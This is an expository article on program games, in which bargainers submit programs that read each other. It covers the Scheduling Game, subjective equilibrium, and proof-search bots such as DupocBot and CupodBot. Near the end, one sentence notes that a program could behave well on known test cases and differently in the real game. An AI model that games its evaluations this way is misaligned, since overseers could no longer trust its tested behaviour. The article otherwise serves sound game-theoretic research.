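# Choosing Actions by Predicting How an Opponent's Program Will Respond in Bargaining

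## Bargaining between programs that read each other

In game theory, a bargaining problem has several efficient outcomes that the players rank differently, and a worse outcome if they fail to settle on one. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, when no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. For example, a buyer and seller haggling over a price would both gain from some agreement but disagree about which. Legal settlements, border disputes and the division of emission cuts between countries are also bargaining problems.

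A small literature, beginning in the 1980s, covers games in which players hand their decisions to computer programs that can read each other before acting. Each program is a conditional commitment, meaning a binding policy whose action depends on what the other player has committed to. Such commitments make agreement easier in some games, but in bargaining the players can still fail to agree. One way to find out why is to consider how a player believes the other side's program would respond to each of her possible actions, and which action then looks best to her.

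### The Scheduling Game

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) use a small example called the Scheduling Game. Two people want to meet, and each has an AI assistant choose one of three time slots. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot. Each cell lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
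|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meeting in Slot 1 is efficient because any change that helps player 2 hurts player 1. Slot 2 is efficient for the same reason, with the players reversed. Slot 3 is inefficient because moving to Slot 1 would raise player 1's payoff from 1 to 3 without changing player 2's, though both players would still rather meet in Slot 3 than not meet. They could also agree to toss a coin between Slots 1 and 2, which would give each of them 2 on average. This is another efficient outcome, but player 1 would still prefer Slot 1 for certain, and player 2 would prefer Slot 2.

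Miscoordination occurs when each player makes a demand that is part of some efficient outcome, but the demands are incompatible. If player 1 holds out for Slot 1 and player 2 for Slot 2, both get nothing, though neither wanted the meeting to fail. The difficulty is settling on the same slot. Once they have, neither can do better by switching alone, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

### Program games

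In a program game, the players of some underlying game (the base game) do not choose actions. Each submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action in the base game. If player 1 submits p₁ and player 2 submits p₂, player 1's action is p₁(p₂) and player 2's action is p₂(p₁). The payoffs then come from the base game's table:

U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), and likewise for player 2.

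Here u₁ is player 1's payoff from a pair of actions, and U₁ is her payoff from a pair of programs. In the standard version, the players submit their programs at the same time, so neither player sees the other's program before writing her own, but the programs read each other.

The simplest programs are constant, meaning they ignore their input and always return the same action. Player 1 might well submit "always Slot 1", which is her firm program. DiGiovanni and colleagues set against it a flexible program, which concedes only to a firm one. Player 2's flexible program returns Slot 1 if the other program's text is "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. Player 1's flexible program is the mirror image. The four possible pairings give the following payoffs.

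| | Player 2 firm | Player 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 firm** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 flexible** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the bottom right cell, two flexible programs clash because neither finds the text "always Slot 1" or "always Slot 2" in the other, so each returns its owner's favourite slot.

The response of an opponent's program is the action it returns when given one's own program. The same opponent's program can respond differently depending on which program it is given. For example, player 2's flexible program returns Slot 1 when player 1 submits her firm program, and Slot 2 when she submits her flexible one. Player 1 therefore chooses which response she will get when she chooses her program, though she may not know in advance what it will be.

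Like the first table, the second has two good cells that the players rank differently and two cells worth nothing. With this short menu of programs, the ability to read code changes the dispute from one over slots to one over programs, but does not settle it. Player 1's better choice depends on her belief, written β, about which program player 2 will choose.

All of this assumes that every program halts, whatever program it plays against. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains how this can fail. An obvious strategy is to simulate the opponent's program and then pick the best reply. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither returns an action. Howard proposes requiring an answer within a fixed time or number of steps. Other papers instead restrict which programs are allowed, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source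 Game Theory* (2026) calls a suitable set "mutually halting".

Few real negotiators can show an opponent their exact decision rule, but there are approximations. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out that one company can read another's bylaws, just as one software system can read another's source code. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention climate bills that bind a country only if other countries' bills contain certain terms, and blockchain contracts that execute depending on other contracts. They also concede that the program game is idealized because it assumes that players can read each other's programs precisely and agree to take part. Software agents come closest to meeting these conditions, which is why much of the recent work concerns AI systems. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for instance, uses the same set-up,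 called an "open-source game", to experiment with language models.

### The program that cooperates with its own copy

The best-known result in program games concerns a different problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Howard's version, both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

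Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, the remaining program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, traces the device to John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In his account, the device gives an exact meaning to the promise "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". The same construction supports many other outcomes as equilibria, in this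 game and in others.

Howard had described the same program before Tennenholtz, in 1988, under the name MIRROR. As his paper went to press, he learned that R. P. McAfee had established the result independently in an unpublished article of 1984. MIRROR has to compare the opponent's text with its own, but it can't store its own full text, because it would then have to be longer than itself. Howard's solution is to store only the first half, in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text opens with that passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks, which is how its own text is built. He printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. He also imagined a tournament with five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. Each MIRROR totals 13, getting 2 from each of the other four copies and 1 from each of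 the five defectors, while each defector totals 9, getting 1 from each of its nine opponents.

The result is fragile. As Howard himself observed, programs that differ only in spacing count as different programs, so two players who submit them will defect against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can at least try to avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so neither has a reason to resist a text that leads to cooperation.

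The Scheduling Game gives them such a reason. A text-matching program for that game has to name a slot. For example, it might return Slot 1 if the other program is identical to it, and its owner's favourite slot otherwise. Player 1 would like both sides to submit this program, but Player 2 would prefer a version that names Slot 2. If each submits the version she prefers, the texts differ, both programs return their owners' favourites, and the meeting does not take place. Text matching removes the temptation to break an agreement, but that temptation is not what makes the Scheduling Game difficult.

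### Why would demands ever clash?

The programs described so far are crude. The players could write much better ones that detect and avoid incompatible demands. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni asks why two AI bargainers, Alice and Bob, might still end up with incompatible demands even if they can make fully credible conditional commitments and have overcome any problem of private information.

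The puzzle is hard to dismiss because it sets aside two standard explanations of costly conflict. The first is that the parties cannot commit to a peaceful bargain that both would prefer, but credible programs let them do so. The second is private information. In an example from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), a strong country refuses inspectors who could prove its strength because they would also discover its weak point, and war can follow. The paper shows that efficient outcomes can be equilibria when each side can commit to revealing its information only if the other side has made the matching commitment, so conditional disclosure may reduce this cause of conflict.

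With both explanations ruled out, we still need to know why agents who can make their commitments depend on each other's would fail to select the same equilibrium. DiGiovanni grants that describing the clash as a failure to select the same one of several equilibria points toward the problem, but this description doesn't explain the failure. An explanation must show what each agent could have done to prevent the clash and why she might have declined to do it.

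### Before and after the programs are locked in

In the program game, players make all their strategic choices at one moment, when both submit their programs. Spreading the process over time helps show what an agent might do to avoid a clash. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) does this by dividing the process into two phases at time T, the first time at which both agents know which single program the other has committed to.

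Bargaining itself begins after T. Alice and Bob compete for a resource, and each credibly reports a demand or offer to the other, along with a policy for outside options. This policy specifies what the agent will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. If the demands are incompatible, for example because Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob has locked in one for 70%, each agent carries out the outside option specified by its policy.

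Each agent's program determines both reports, and can take into account the other agent's program and other features of the situation, such as whether third parties are watching. DiGiovanni gives a deliberately simple example. Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept that demand. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and fights if the two sides disagree. Alice would take the whole resource if Bob always gave in, but she would fight if he insisted on 70%, even though her policy would have let her settle for half.

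Before T, the agents are still choosing their programs, and at any moment each can do one of three things. She can commit credibly to a constraint on her program. The constraint may specify the whole program or only part of it, such as never accepting less than half or leaving the remaining choices to a successor. She can open or close an information channel, such as a server both sides trust, through which she learns whether the other agent has made a commitment. Or she can prepare, by thinking further or by developing new ways to make commitments credible.

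A player might close the channel through which she learns about her opponent's program to discourage him from committing early. Suppose that Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, hoping she will learn of it and adjust. If he can see that she has closed the channel, he loses this reason to commit early, because his commitment cannot influence her. DiGiovanni notes that closing the channel is risky because Bob may do the same, and then the two may bargain through programs that each wrote without knowing about the other's.

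Like the program game, the model assumes that commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information, and that only two agents interact, so reputation plays no explicit part. DiGiovanni expects, without offering a proof, that relaxing the first two assumptions would not qualitatively change the most promising ways of reducing conflict. Unlike the program game, the model does not require that the agents commit simultaneously or all at once, be able to verify each other's source code, or hold accurate beliefs about each other's commitments before T.

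That last point means their demands may be incompatible. Alice and Bob each choose a program while unsure of the other's, and by the time they learn more at T, they can't choose again. Bob has two obvious ways to avoid this: he could find out what Alice's program demands before committing to his own, or he could submit a program that lowers his demand if the two are incompatible. Either would help him if her program's demands didn't depend on what he does, but she may have written it to demand more if he takes these precautions.

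## Evaluating an action by the response it is expected to get

Whether either of Bob's precautions would help him depends on how Alice's program would respond to it. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* generalizes this observation into a method for explaining what bargainers do.

The method treats bargaining as an ordinary decision under uncertainty, in which the opponent's program is one of the things the bargainer is unsure about. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that there is "no special concept of rationality" for situations where the outcome depends on more than one agent. On this view, an opponent's choice is an uncertain fact about the world, like whether a natural disaster will happen. The opponent's preferences matter only because they help predict that choice.

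### The steps of the method

1. List the actions the agent could take. She might commit to a particular program, look at the opponent's program first, or add a clause to her own.
2. For each action, state what the agent believes the opponent's program would do in response.
3. Say why she would believe that.
4. Compare the results she expects, and see which action looks best to her.

Bob could look first, but he believes that Alice's program would then demand more of him. He believes this because Alice would gain from writing it that way: someone who looks probably did so to adapt to what he sees, so he is likely to give in to a high demand. Bob therefore expects looking to remove the risk of conflict but bring him a worse deal, while committing without looking keeps both the risk and the chance of a better deal. The same reasoning applies to a clause in Bob's program that lowers his demand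 after a clash, except that Alice's program would react to the clause instead of to his looking.

Whether Bob refuses to look depends on his values, his tolerance for risk and his chances of winning a conflict, so the method alone cannot establish that he will. DiGiovanni claims only that each precaution can fail, and rejects the view that incompatible demands, or the risk of a costly conflict, are inevitable or rational.

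DiGiovanni also leaves open how the agent makes the comparison in step 4. The agent may maximize expected utility or weigh the value and likelihood of the possible consequences in some other way. Expected utility is the usual choice in game theory and gives a simple formula.

### The expected value of a program

Suppose player 1 is choosing which program to submit. Let β₁(p₂) be the probability that she assigns to player 2 submitting the program p₂. The value to her of submitting p₁ is then

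V₁(p₁) = Σ β₁(p₂) × u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where the sum runs over every program p₂ that she thinks possible. To work it out, she pairs p₁ with each of those programs in turn, finds the two actions that result, and looks up her payoff from them. She multiplies each payoff by the probability of the program that led to it, and adds up the results.

In an ordinary game with simultaneous moves, she would instead hold beliefs about player 2's action, and the value of her own action a₁ would be

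V₁(a₁) = Σ β₁(a₂) × u₁(a₁, a₂).

Here the probability of each a₂ is the same whichever action she considers, so she can predict what player 2 will do, treat the prediction as fixed, and pick her best reply.

Player 1 can't do this in a program game, because p₁ enters the formula twice, the second time as the input to player 2's program. Changing p₁ leaves β₁ unchanged but may change the actions that the programs covered by β₁ return. Player 1 can therefore predict what player 2 will do only for a particular program she is considering submitting.

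We can make this explicit by adding up the probabilities of all the programs that would return a₂ when given p₁. Call the total R(a₂ | p₁). If p₁ is a constant program that always returns a₁, its value is

V₁(p₁) = Σ R(a₂ | p₁) × u₁(a₁, a₂),

with the sum now running over player 2's actions. This looks like the formula for an ordinary game, except that the probabilities depend on which program player 1 submits.

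As a result, two programs that always act alike can differ in value. The program "Slot 1, whatever the other program says" returns Slot 1 every time, just as "always Slot 1" does. But player 2's flexible program concedes only to the exact text "always Slot 1", so player 1 gets 3 by submitting that text and 0 by submitting the other.

The formula requires player 1 to have probabilities for what her opponent will submit, and theorists disagree about how to justify them. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, conclude that the standard construction of subjective probabilities does not apply to an adversary's choices, but they offer another construction, supported by axioms, that does. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* defends the subjective approach by arguing that it keeps advice about how to play a game separate from theories of how people actually play it.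 The method here belongs with the theories of behavior, because it works out what a bargainer would do given her beliefs without recommending those beliefs to her.

### A clash in the Scheduling Game

DiGiovanni and colleagues use the Scheduling Game to show how two players who both reason this way can end up with nothing. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to submit the flexible program with probability q and the firm program, "always Slot 2", with probability 1 − q. The table gives player 1's payoff from some of the programs she might submit.

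| Player 1 submits | Against flexible (probability q) | Against firm (probability 1 − q) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always Slot 1" (firm) | 3 | 0 | 3q |
| "Always Slot 2" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Always Slot 3" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her own flexible program | 0 | 1 | 1 − q |

No program missing from the table can earn player 1 more than 1, because both of player 2's programs return Slot 2 unless player 1 submits the exact text "always Slot 1", and her best response to Slot 2 is to return Slot 2 herself. Her firm program is therefore the best choice when 3q > 1, or q > 1/3. If she thinks the two programs are equally likely, the firm program has an expected payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 for conceding. If she gives the flexible program a one in five chance, the firm program's expected payoff falls to 0.6 and she should concede.

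DiGiovanni and colleagues say only that player 1 must think the flexible program "sufficiently likely". The threshold of 1/3 comes from the payoffs in this game and from assigning all the remaining probability to the firm program. The threshold would be higher if missing the meeting were worse for player 1. For example, if missing it gave each player −2 instead of 0, using the firm program would be worth 3q − 2(1 − q) to player 1, and she would prefer it to conceding only if q were above 3/5.

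Now suppose player 2 reasons the same way and also thinks the other side is more than 1/3 likely to be flexible. Player 2 then submits "always Slot 2" while player 1 submits "always Slot 1". The meeting does not take place, and both get 0.

Each player was counting on a flexible opponent and met a firm one. Either player would have conceded if she had known this, and received 1 instead of 0. But neither made a mistake in her reasoning. With q at 1/2, the firm program was worth more to player 1 than conceding, and she knew when she submitted it that there was an even chance of a clash. Her choice was best *ex ante*, before she knew the opponent's program, but turned out badly *ex post*, once she knew it.

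Step 3 shows that the players also misjudged each other's beliefs. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that player 1 might expect a flexible program because such a program lets player 2 take advantage of an opponent who yields and avoid a clash with one who is firm. It earns player 2 a payoff of 1 against "always Slot 1" and 3 against "always Slot 2", and no program could get more from either opponent. It is therefore an excellent choice if player 2 expects player 1 either to be firm or to yield. But player 2 expected player 1 to be flexible, and the best answer to a flexible opponent is to be firm.

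The players also miss each other if both are less confident. If both put q below 1/3, both concede, so player 1 submits "always Slot 2" and player 2 submits "always Slot 1". The next table shows all four combinations, assuming that a player who concedes submits a constant program.

| | Player 2's q above 1/3 (submits "always Slot 2") | Player 2's q below 1/3 (submits "always Slot 1") |
|---|---|---|
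| **Player 1's q above 1/3 (submits "always Slot 1")** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1's q below 1/3 (submits "always Slot 2")** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The two players meet only if one is above the threshold and the other is below it, so they fail to meet when both are confident or both are doubtful.

Using a different rule in step 4 does not remove the difficulty either. A very cautious player might ignore the probabilities and rank programs by the worst payoff she could get from each. The firm program could get her 0, while "always Slot 2" gets her 1 against both of the programs she considers possible. She therefore concedes however large q is, unless she is certain that her opponent is flexible. Two players this cautious always end up in the bottom right cell.

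### Subjective equilibrium

DiGiovanni and colleagues describe the outcome of this example as a subjective equilibrium. This is a set of programs and beliefs in which each program is best given its owner's beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are accurate. Formally, the programs p₁* and p₂* and the beliefs β₁ and β₂ form a subjective equilibrium if

- p₁* maximizes Σ β₁(p₂) × U₁(p₁, p₂) over all the programs p₁ that player 1 could submit, and
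- p₂* maximizes Σ β₂(p₁) × U₂(p₁, p₂) over all the programs p₂ that player 2 could submit.

The two firm programs meet this definition if both players put q above 1/3. They are not a program equilibrium, because if either player's program stayed fixed, the other player would gain by switching to a program that concedes.

The definition does not require any relation between player 1's beliefs and the program that player 2 actually submits. She may even assign some probability to programs that player 2 cannot submit.

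The term comes from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In *Subjective games and equilibria* (1995), they point out that the standard equilibrium concepts require objective knowledge of the game and of opponents' strategies, which players often lack. Kalai and Lehrer replace this knowledge with each player's own assessments. They find that players who repeatedly choose what is best by these assessments converge to a subjective equilibrium.

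The earlier paper *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1991) adds a condition that the definition above leaves out. In a subjective equilibrium of a game that the same players repeat indefinitely, actual play must match what each player's beliefs predict. What the players observe can then only strengthen their beliefs. If they can also observe each other's actions perfectly, their behavior is close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

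The two firm programs would fail this stricter test. If the principals tried to meet every week and player 2's program never changed, player 1 would learn from the first missed meeting that the program is firm, because the flexible one would have given way. She could concede from the second week on, although player 2 might have drawn the same conclusion about her and be about to concede too. In the one-off program game, she learns that the program is firm only after she has committed.

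However, repetition may not correct a mistaken belief about how player 2 would respond to a program that player 1 never submits. Suppose player 1 puts q below 1/3 and submits "always Slot 2" each week. Player 2's flexible and firm programs both respond with Slot 2, so if player 1 sees only the slots and never the code, she can't tell which program she is facing. She might accept a payoff of 1 for years when "always Slot 1" would have gotten her 3.

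Learning can also fail because a player never considered the right possibility. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that learn by updating their beliefs about the world, including the other agents in it and their own future behavior. The agents' predictions converge to the truth if the truth is among the hypotheses they started with, a condition called a "grain of truth". Two players who both concede in the Scheduling Game do not satisfy this condition. Player 1 considered only "always Slot 2" and the flexible program, but player 2 submitted "always Slot 1", so updating her probabilities would never lead her to the right program.

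### What an explanation must include

To explain a failed bargain by this method, we have to say which programs each side considered, what response it expected to each, and what grounds it had for those expectations. We also have to show that each side submitted the program that did best given those expectations. Saying that Bob held firm because he did not want to be exploited is not enough, since this leaves out what he thought Alice's program would do if he gave way.

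Evaluating an action this way often involves predicted responses to actions that nobody took. If Bob submitted a firm program, we can observe how Alice's program responded to it. But he chose it partly because of how he thought her program would have responded to a softer one. Two analysts could therefore agree on everything that happened and still disagree about why the bargain failed.

This gives an analyst a good deal of freedom to pick beliefs that produce the result she wants to explain. In the Scheduling Game, there are beliefs that justify each of player 1's constant programs:

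- "Always Slot 1" is best if she is sure that player 2's program is flexible.
- "Always Slot 2" is best if she is sure that player 2's program is firm.
- "Always Slot 3" is as good as anything else if she is sure that player 2's program returns Slot 3 to that exact text and Slot 2 to every other. It earns her 1, and no other program earns more.

The same is true of player 2, with Slots 1 and 2 reversed. Any of the nine outcomes in the payoff table can therefore occur in some subjective equilibrium, whether or not the players manage to meet. So showing that a clash is consistent with some set of beliefs explains very little. To explain the clash, we have to ask why anyone would hold those beliefs, which we do in step 3.

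One way to limit this freedom is to restrict which beliefs count as reasonable. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022), which develops methods for analyzing data on strategic behavior, holds that any sensible notion of equilibrium must keep players' beliefs from being "too arbitrary", and in particular from contradicting the information available to them in equilibrium. This restriction helps when players can learn from a record of similar encounters, but much less in a single bargain where both sides commit before seeing anything.

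DiGiovanni considers how Alice might forecast Bob's choice of program from his past dealings with other agents. Those choices reflected what Bob then believed about how others reason, and he has presumably revised those beliefs since. The stakes may also have been much lower. It is unclear how Alice should extrapolate from such evidence, and even with a long record, two sensible forecasters could arrive at different values of q. In the Scheduling Game, those values could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

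A safer approach is to look for conclusions that do not depend on one particular belief. In their main results, DiGiovanni and colleagues state a condition on players' beliefs and prove that, under any beliefs that satisfy it, a player does at least as well in expectation with a certain kind of program as with the one she would otherwise have used. A critic of such a result has to dispute the condition, because the result does not depend on a conveniently chosen number.

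An analysis can also go wrong in step 1, by leaving out an action that the agent would have preferred. The worked example compared only programs. Suppose player 1 could also look at player 2's program before choosing her own. If she found the flexible program, she would submit "always Slot 1" and get 3. If she found the firm one, she would concede and get 1. Her expected payoff from looking first would therefore be 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. For any q between 0 and 1, this is more than she expects from either conceding or submitting the firm program without looking.

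But this calculation assumes that player 2's program responds the same way whether or not player 1 has looked. In DiGiovanni's model of bargaining, a program's response can depend on whether the other player has looked. If the flexible program returned Slot 2 to anyone who had looked, player 1 would face Slot 2 in either case, and looking would be worth only 1. The firm program would then be her best choice again whenever q was above 1/3.

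## Predicting what an opponent's program will do

In the Scheduling Game, each program's response was easy to predict because the programs only compared short texts. With longer programs, a player has to work out the response from the code. She does this before submitting anything, for each program she thinks her opponent might choose. Her own program may do it again when it runs, using the code the opponent actually submitted. The player and her program can each either run the code to see what it returns or try to prove something about it.

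### Running the other program

A cautious way to use simulation is to test the opponent's program against a simple one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* includes TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent's program against one that always cooperates, then takes the same action the opponent took in that run. This test can mislead TitForTatBot when it faces OBot, another program in the paper. OBot cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate both with a program that always cooperates and with one that always defects. OBot passes TitForTatBot's test, so TitForTatBot cooperates, but OBot defects because TitForTatBot would not cooperate with a program that always defects.

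To avoid such mistakes, a program could simulate its opponent's response to its own code. But as Howard observed, two programs that do this simulate each other forever. To prevent this, *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program that cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and returns the resulting action.

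When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but every run ends the chain with probability ε. If ε is 0.05, a chain lasts 20 runs on average. The last run returns "cooperate", and each earlier run copies that answer, so both programs are certain to cooperate. They do so even if their texts differ, which removes the main weakness of the text-matching program.

A player gains nothing by switching to a program that always defects if ε is small. With Howard's payoffs, she would get 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation when ε is below one half.

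The remedy works less well in the Scheduling Game, where the program has to return a slot instead of "cooperate". Suppose that with probability ε, player 1's program returns Slot 1 without simulating and player 2's returns Slot 2, and that otherwise each copies the other's simulated output. A chain of simulations then ends in Slot 1 or Slot 2, depending on which program stops it, and the two are almost equally likely when ε is small. Each player's program runs its own chain, so the two return the same slot only about half the time, and each player gets about 1 on average. The players would always meet if both programs returned the same slot when not simulating, but they disagree about which slot that should be.

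### Proving what the other program will do

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of how its opponent will act. Critch and colleagues study a program called DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which later work calls DupocBot. DupocBot checks every text up to its search limit of k characters, looking for a valid proof that the opponent's program will cooperate with it. If it finds a proof, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. A related program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent's program will defect.

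If the proof system proves only true statements, a successful search gives a reliable prediction. DupocBot therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it, and CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A failed search is less informative, because a proof may exist but exceed the length limit. With a limit of 10 characters, for example, CupodBot cooperates with a program that always defects, because it can't prove in 10 characters that the program defects. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

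DupocBot's behavior against a copy of itself is harder to predict. It cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the copy will cooperate, and the copy follows the same rule. Such a proof would seem to need another proof inside it, and so on without end, so the search should fail and both should defect. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection.

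They were wrong, because both copies cooperate once k is large enough. The explanation is a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Write c for the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", and □c for "c has a proof of at most k characters". If such a proof exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so

□c → c.

Anyone can confirm this by reading DupocBot's code, and the proof system can prove it too. The bounded theorem then implies that, for large enough k, c has a proof that fits within the limit. Both searches find a proof, so both programs cooperate.

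The proof avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the argument in four steps:

1. Construct a sentence that says, "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate."
2. Show that if the programs can verify this sentence, they can also verify that both will cooperate.
3. Verifying cooperation makes the programs cooperate, so the sentence is true.
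4. Steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of the sentence. The programs can therefore verify it, and they cooperate.

Two programs can both be likely to cooperate even when neither is certain that the other will. Critch and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is at least one half and the search limit is large enough, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9, this is at least 0.8.

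DupocBot also cooperates with many programs that are not copies of it, as long as it can verify within its limit that they will cooperate. If a program would cooperate but its code is too complicated to analyze, DupocBot defects against it. A player who expects to meet DupocBot therefore has a reason to write clear code.

The main practical objection to proof search is that checking possible proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Oesterheld argues that simulation takes less computation. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, and that if both programs try the known proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. This helps only when the programmers can guess which proof will be needed, and Critch and colleagues leave open whether a version with a more general search would run on an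 ordinary computer.

### Mistaken predictions

When the search limit is large, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot cooperates by default and so looks more generous than DupocBot. The reasoning is the same as before, with defection in place of cooperation. A proof that the copy will defect would make CupodBot defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could behave similarly. Two companies might cooperate mainly because neither knows enough to predict that the other will defect, and stop once they have inspected each other's procedures.

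Experts also mispredict what programs will do. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, they ask what it does against a program that always cooperates, and answer that both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that this is wrong, because DIMCID defects against every program when its search limit is large. If DIMCID finds a proof of its statement, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so finding a proof would make the statement true whatever the opponent did. The bounded theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

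Some responses remain unknown even though the code is fully visible. The paper considers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with its own copy, and determines the outcome of 69. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove, within its limit, that another program's search will fail, and such a proof may be longer than the search itself.

Suppose a program searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, making the proven statement false, so the search must fail. The program therefore defects, but no proof of this fits within k characters.

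These cases add uncertainty that β does not cover. Even if a player knew exactly which program her opponent would submit, she might not be able to work out how it would respond to hers, so she would also have to assign probabilities to its possible responses.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and that CupodBot would cooperate, but they could not prove it. The programs are mirror images, but this does not guarantee that they take opposite actions. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, so one program's search might succeed where the mirrored search failed. If the programs did have to take opposite actions, the conjecture would follow, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

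*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* closes this gap by specifying a proof system that treats the two actions alike. The system consists of standard arithmetic, two symbols for the actions, and an axiom that one symbol equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Mirrored searches therefore succeed or fail together, mirrored programs take opposite actions, and the symmetry argument holds. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever their shared search limit. The proof assistant Lean has checked this result, which applies to the paper's proof system but not to every system that Critch and colleagues had in mind.

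The paper is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither program refers to payoffs, so we can relabel the actions and apply the theorem to bargaining. Leave Slot 3 out of the Scheduling Game, and let "defect" mean Slot 1 and "cooperate" mean Slot 2. If player 1 submits DupocBot and player 2 submits CupodBot, the programs work as follows:

- Player 1's program returns Slot 1 unless it proves that the other program will return Slot 2.
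- Player 2's program returns Slot 2 unless it proves that the other program will return Slot 1.

These improved versions of the players' flexible programs read code more intelligently but still clash. Each returns its owner's favorite slot unless it can prove that the other program will hold firm, in which case it gives way, whatever the other program's exact text. By the theorem, they return Slot 1 and Slot 2, so the meeting does not take place. Each would have given way if it had proved that the other would hold firm. But each holds firm only because its own search for a proof fails, and neither program proves within its limit that the other's search will fail.

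### When a program sees only part of the code

A program may not have its opponent's full code, only information such as which company wrote the opponent or how it behaved in a few tests. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* models this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, instead of the opponent's code.

A transparency map, written τ, determines the distribution. For each program that player 2 might submit, τ₁ specifies the distribution that player 1's program receives, and τ₂ does the same for player 2's program. If the players submit p₁ and p₂, their actions are

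p₁(τ₁(p₂)) and p₂(τ₂(p₁)).

For example, τ₁ might produce the same even split between "always Slot 2" and player 2's flexible program, regardless of which one player 2 submits. Player 1's program then cannot distinguish them, so it must return the same slot against both.

At one extreme, the map assigns probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted, which is equivalent to seeing the full code. At the other extreme, the map produces the same distribution whatever the opponent submits, so it gives no information about the opponent's program. Choosing a program is then equivalent to choosing an action in the base game.

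Partial information about an opponent's program sometimes makes no difference to the equilibria. Suppose each player can always replace her program with one that takes a different action but looks the same to the other player. The paper proves that the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither player randomizes over programs) are then exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. This is because a program cannot reward or punish behavior it cannot detect. A set of known test cases might have this weakness, since a player could submit a program that behaves well on the tests and differently in the game.

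The distribution that a program receives is not the same thing as its owner's belief, β. Player 1 forms β₁ before she submits her program. Her program receives its distribution later, and that distribution depends on player 2's actual program. Both appear in the value of submitting p₁:

V₁(p₁) = Σ β₁(p₂) × u₁(p₁(τ₁(p₂)), p₂(τ₂(p₁))).

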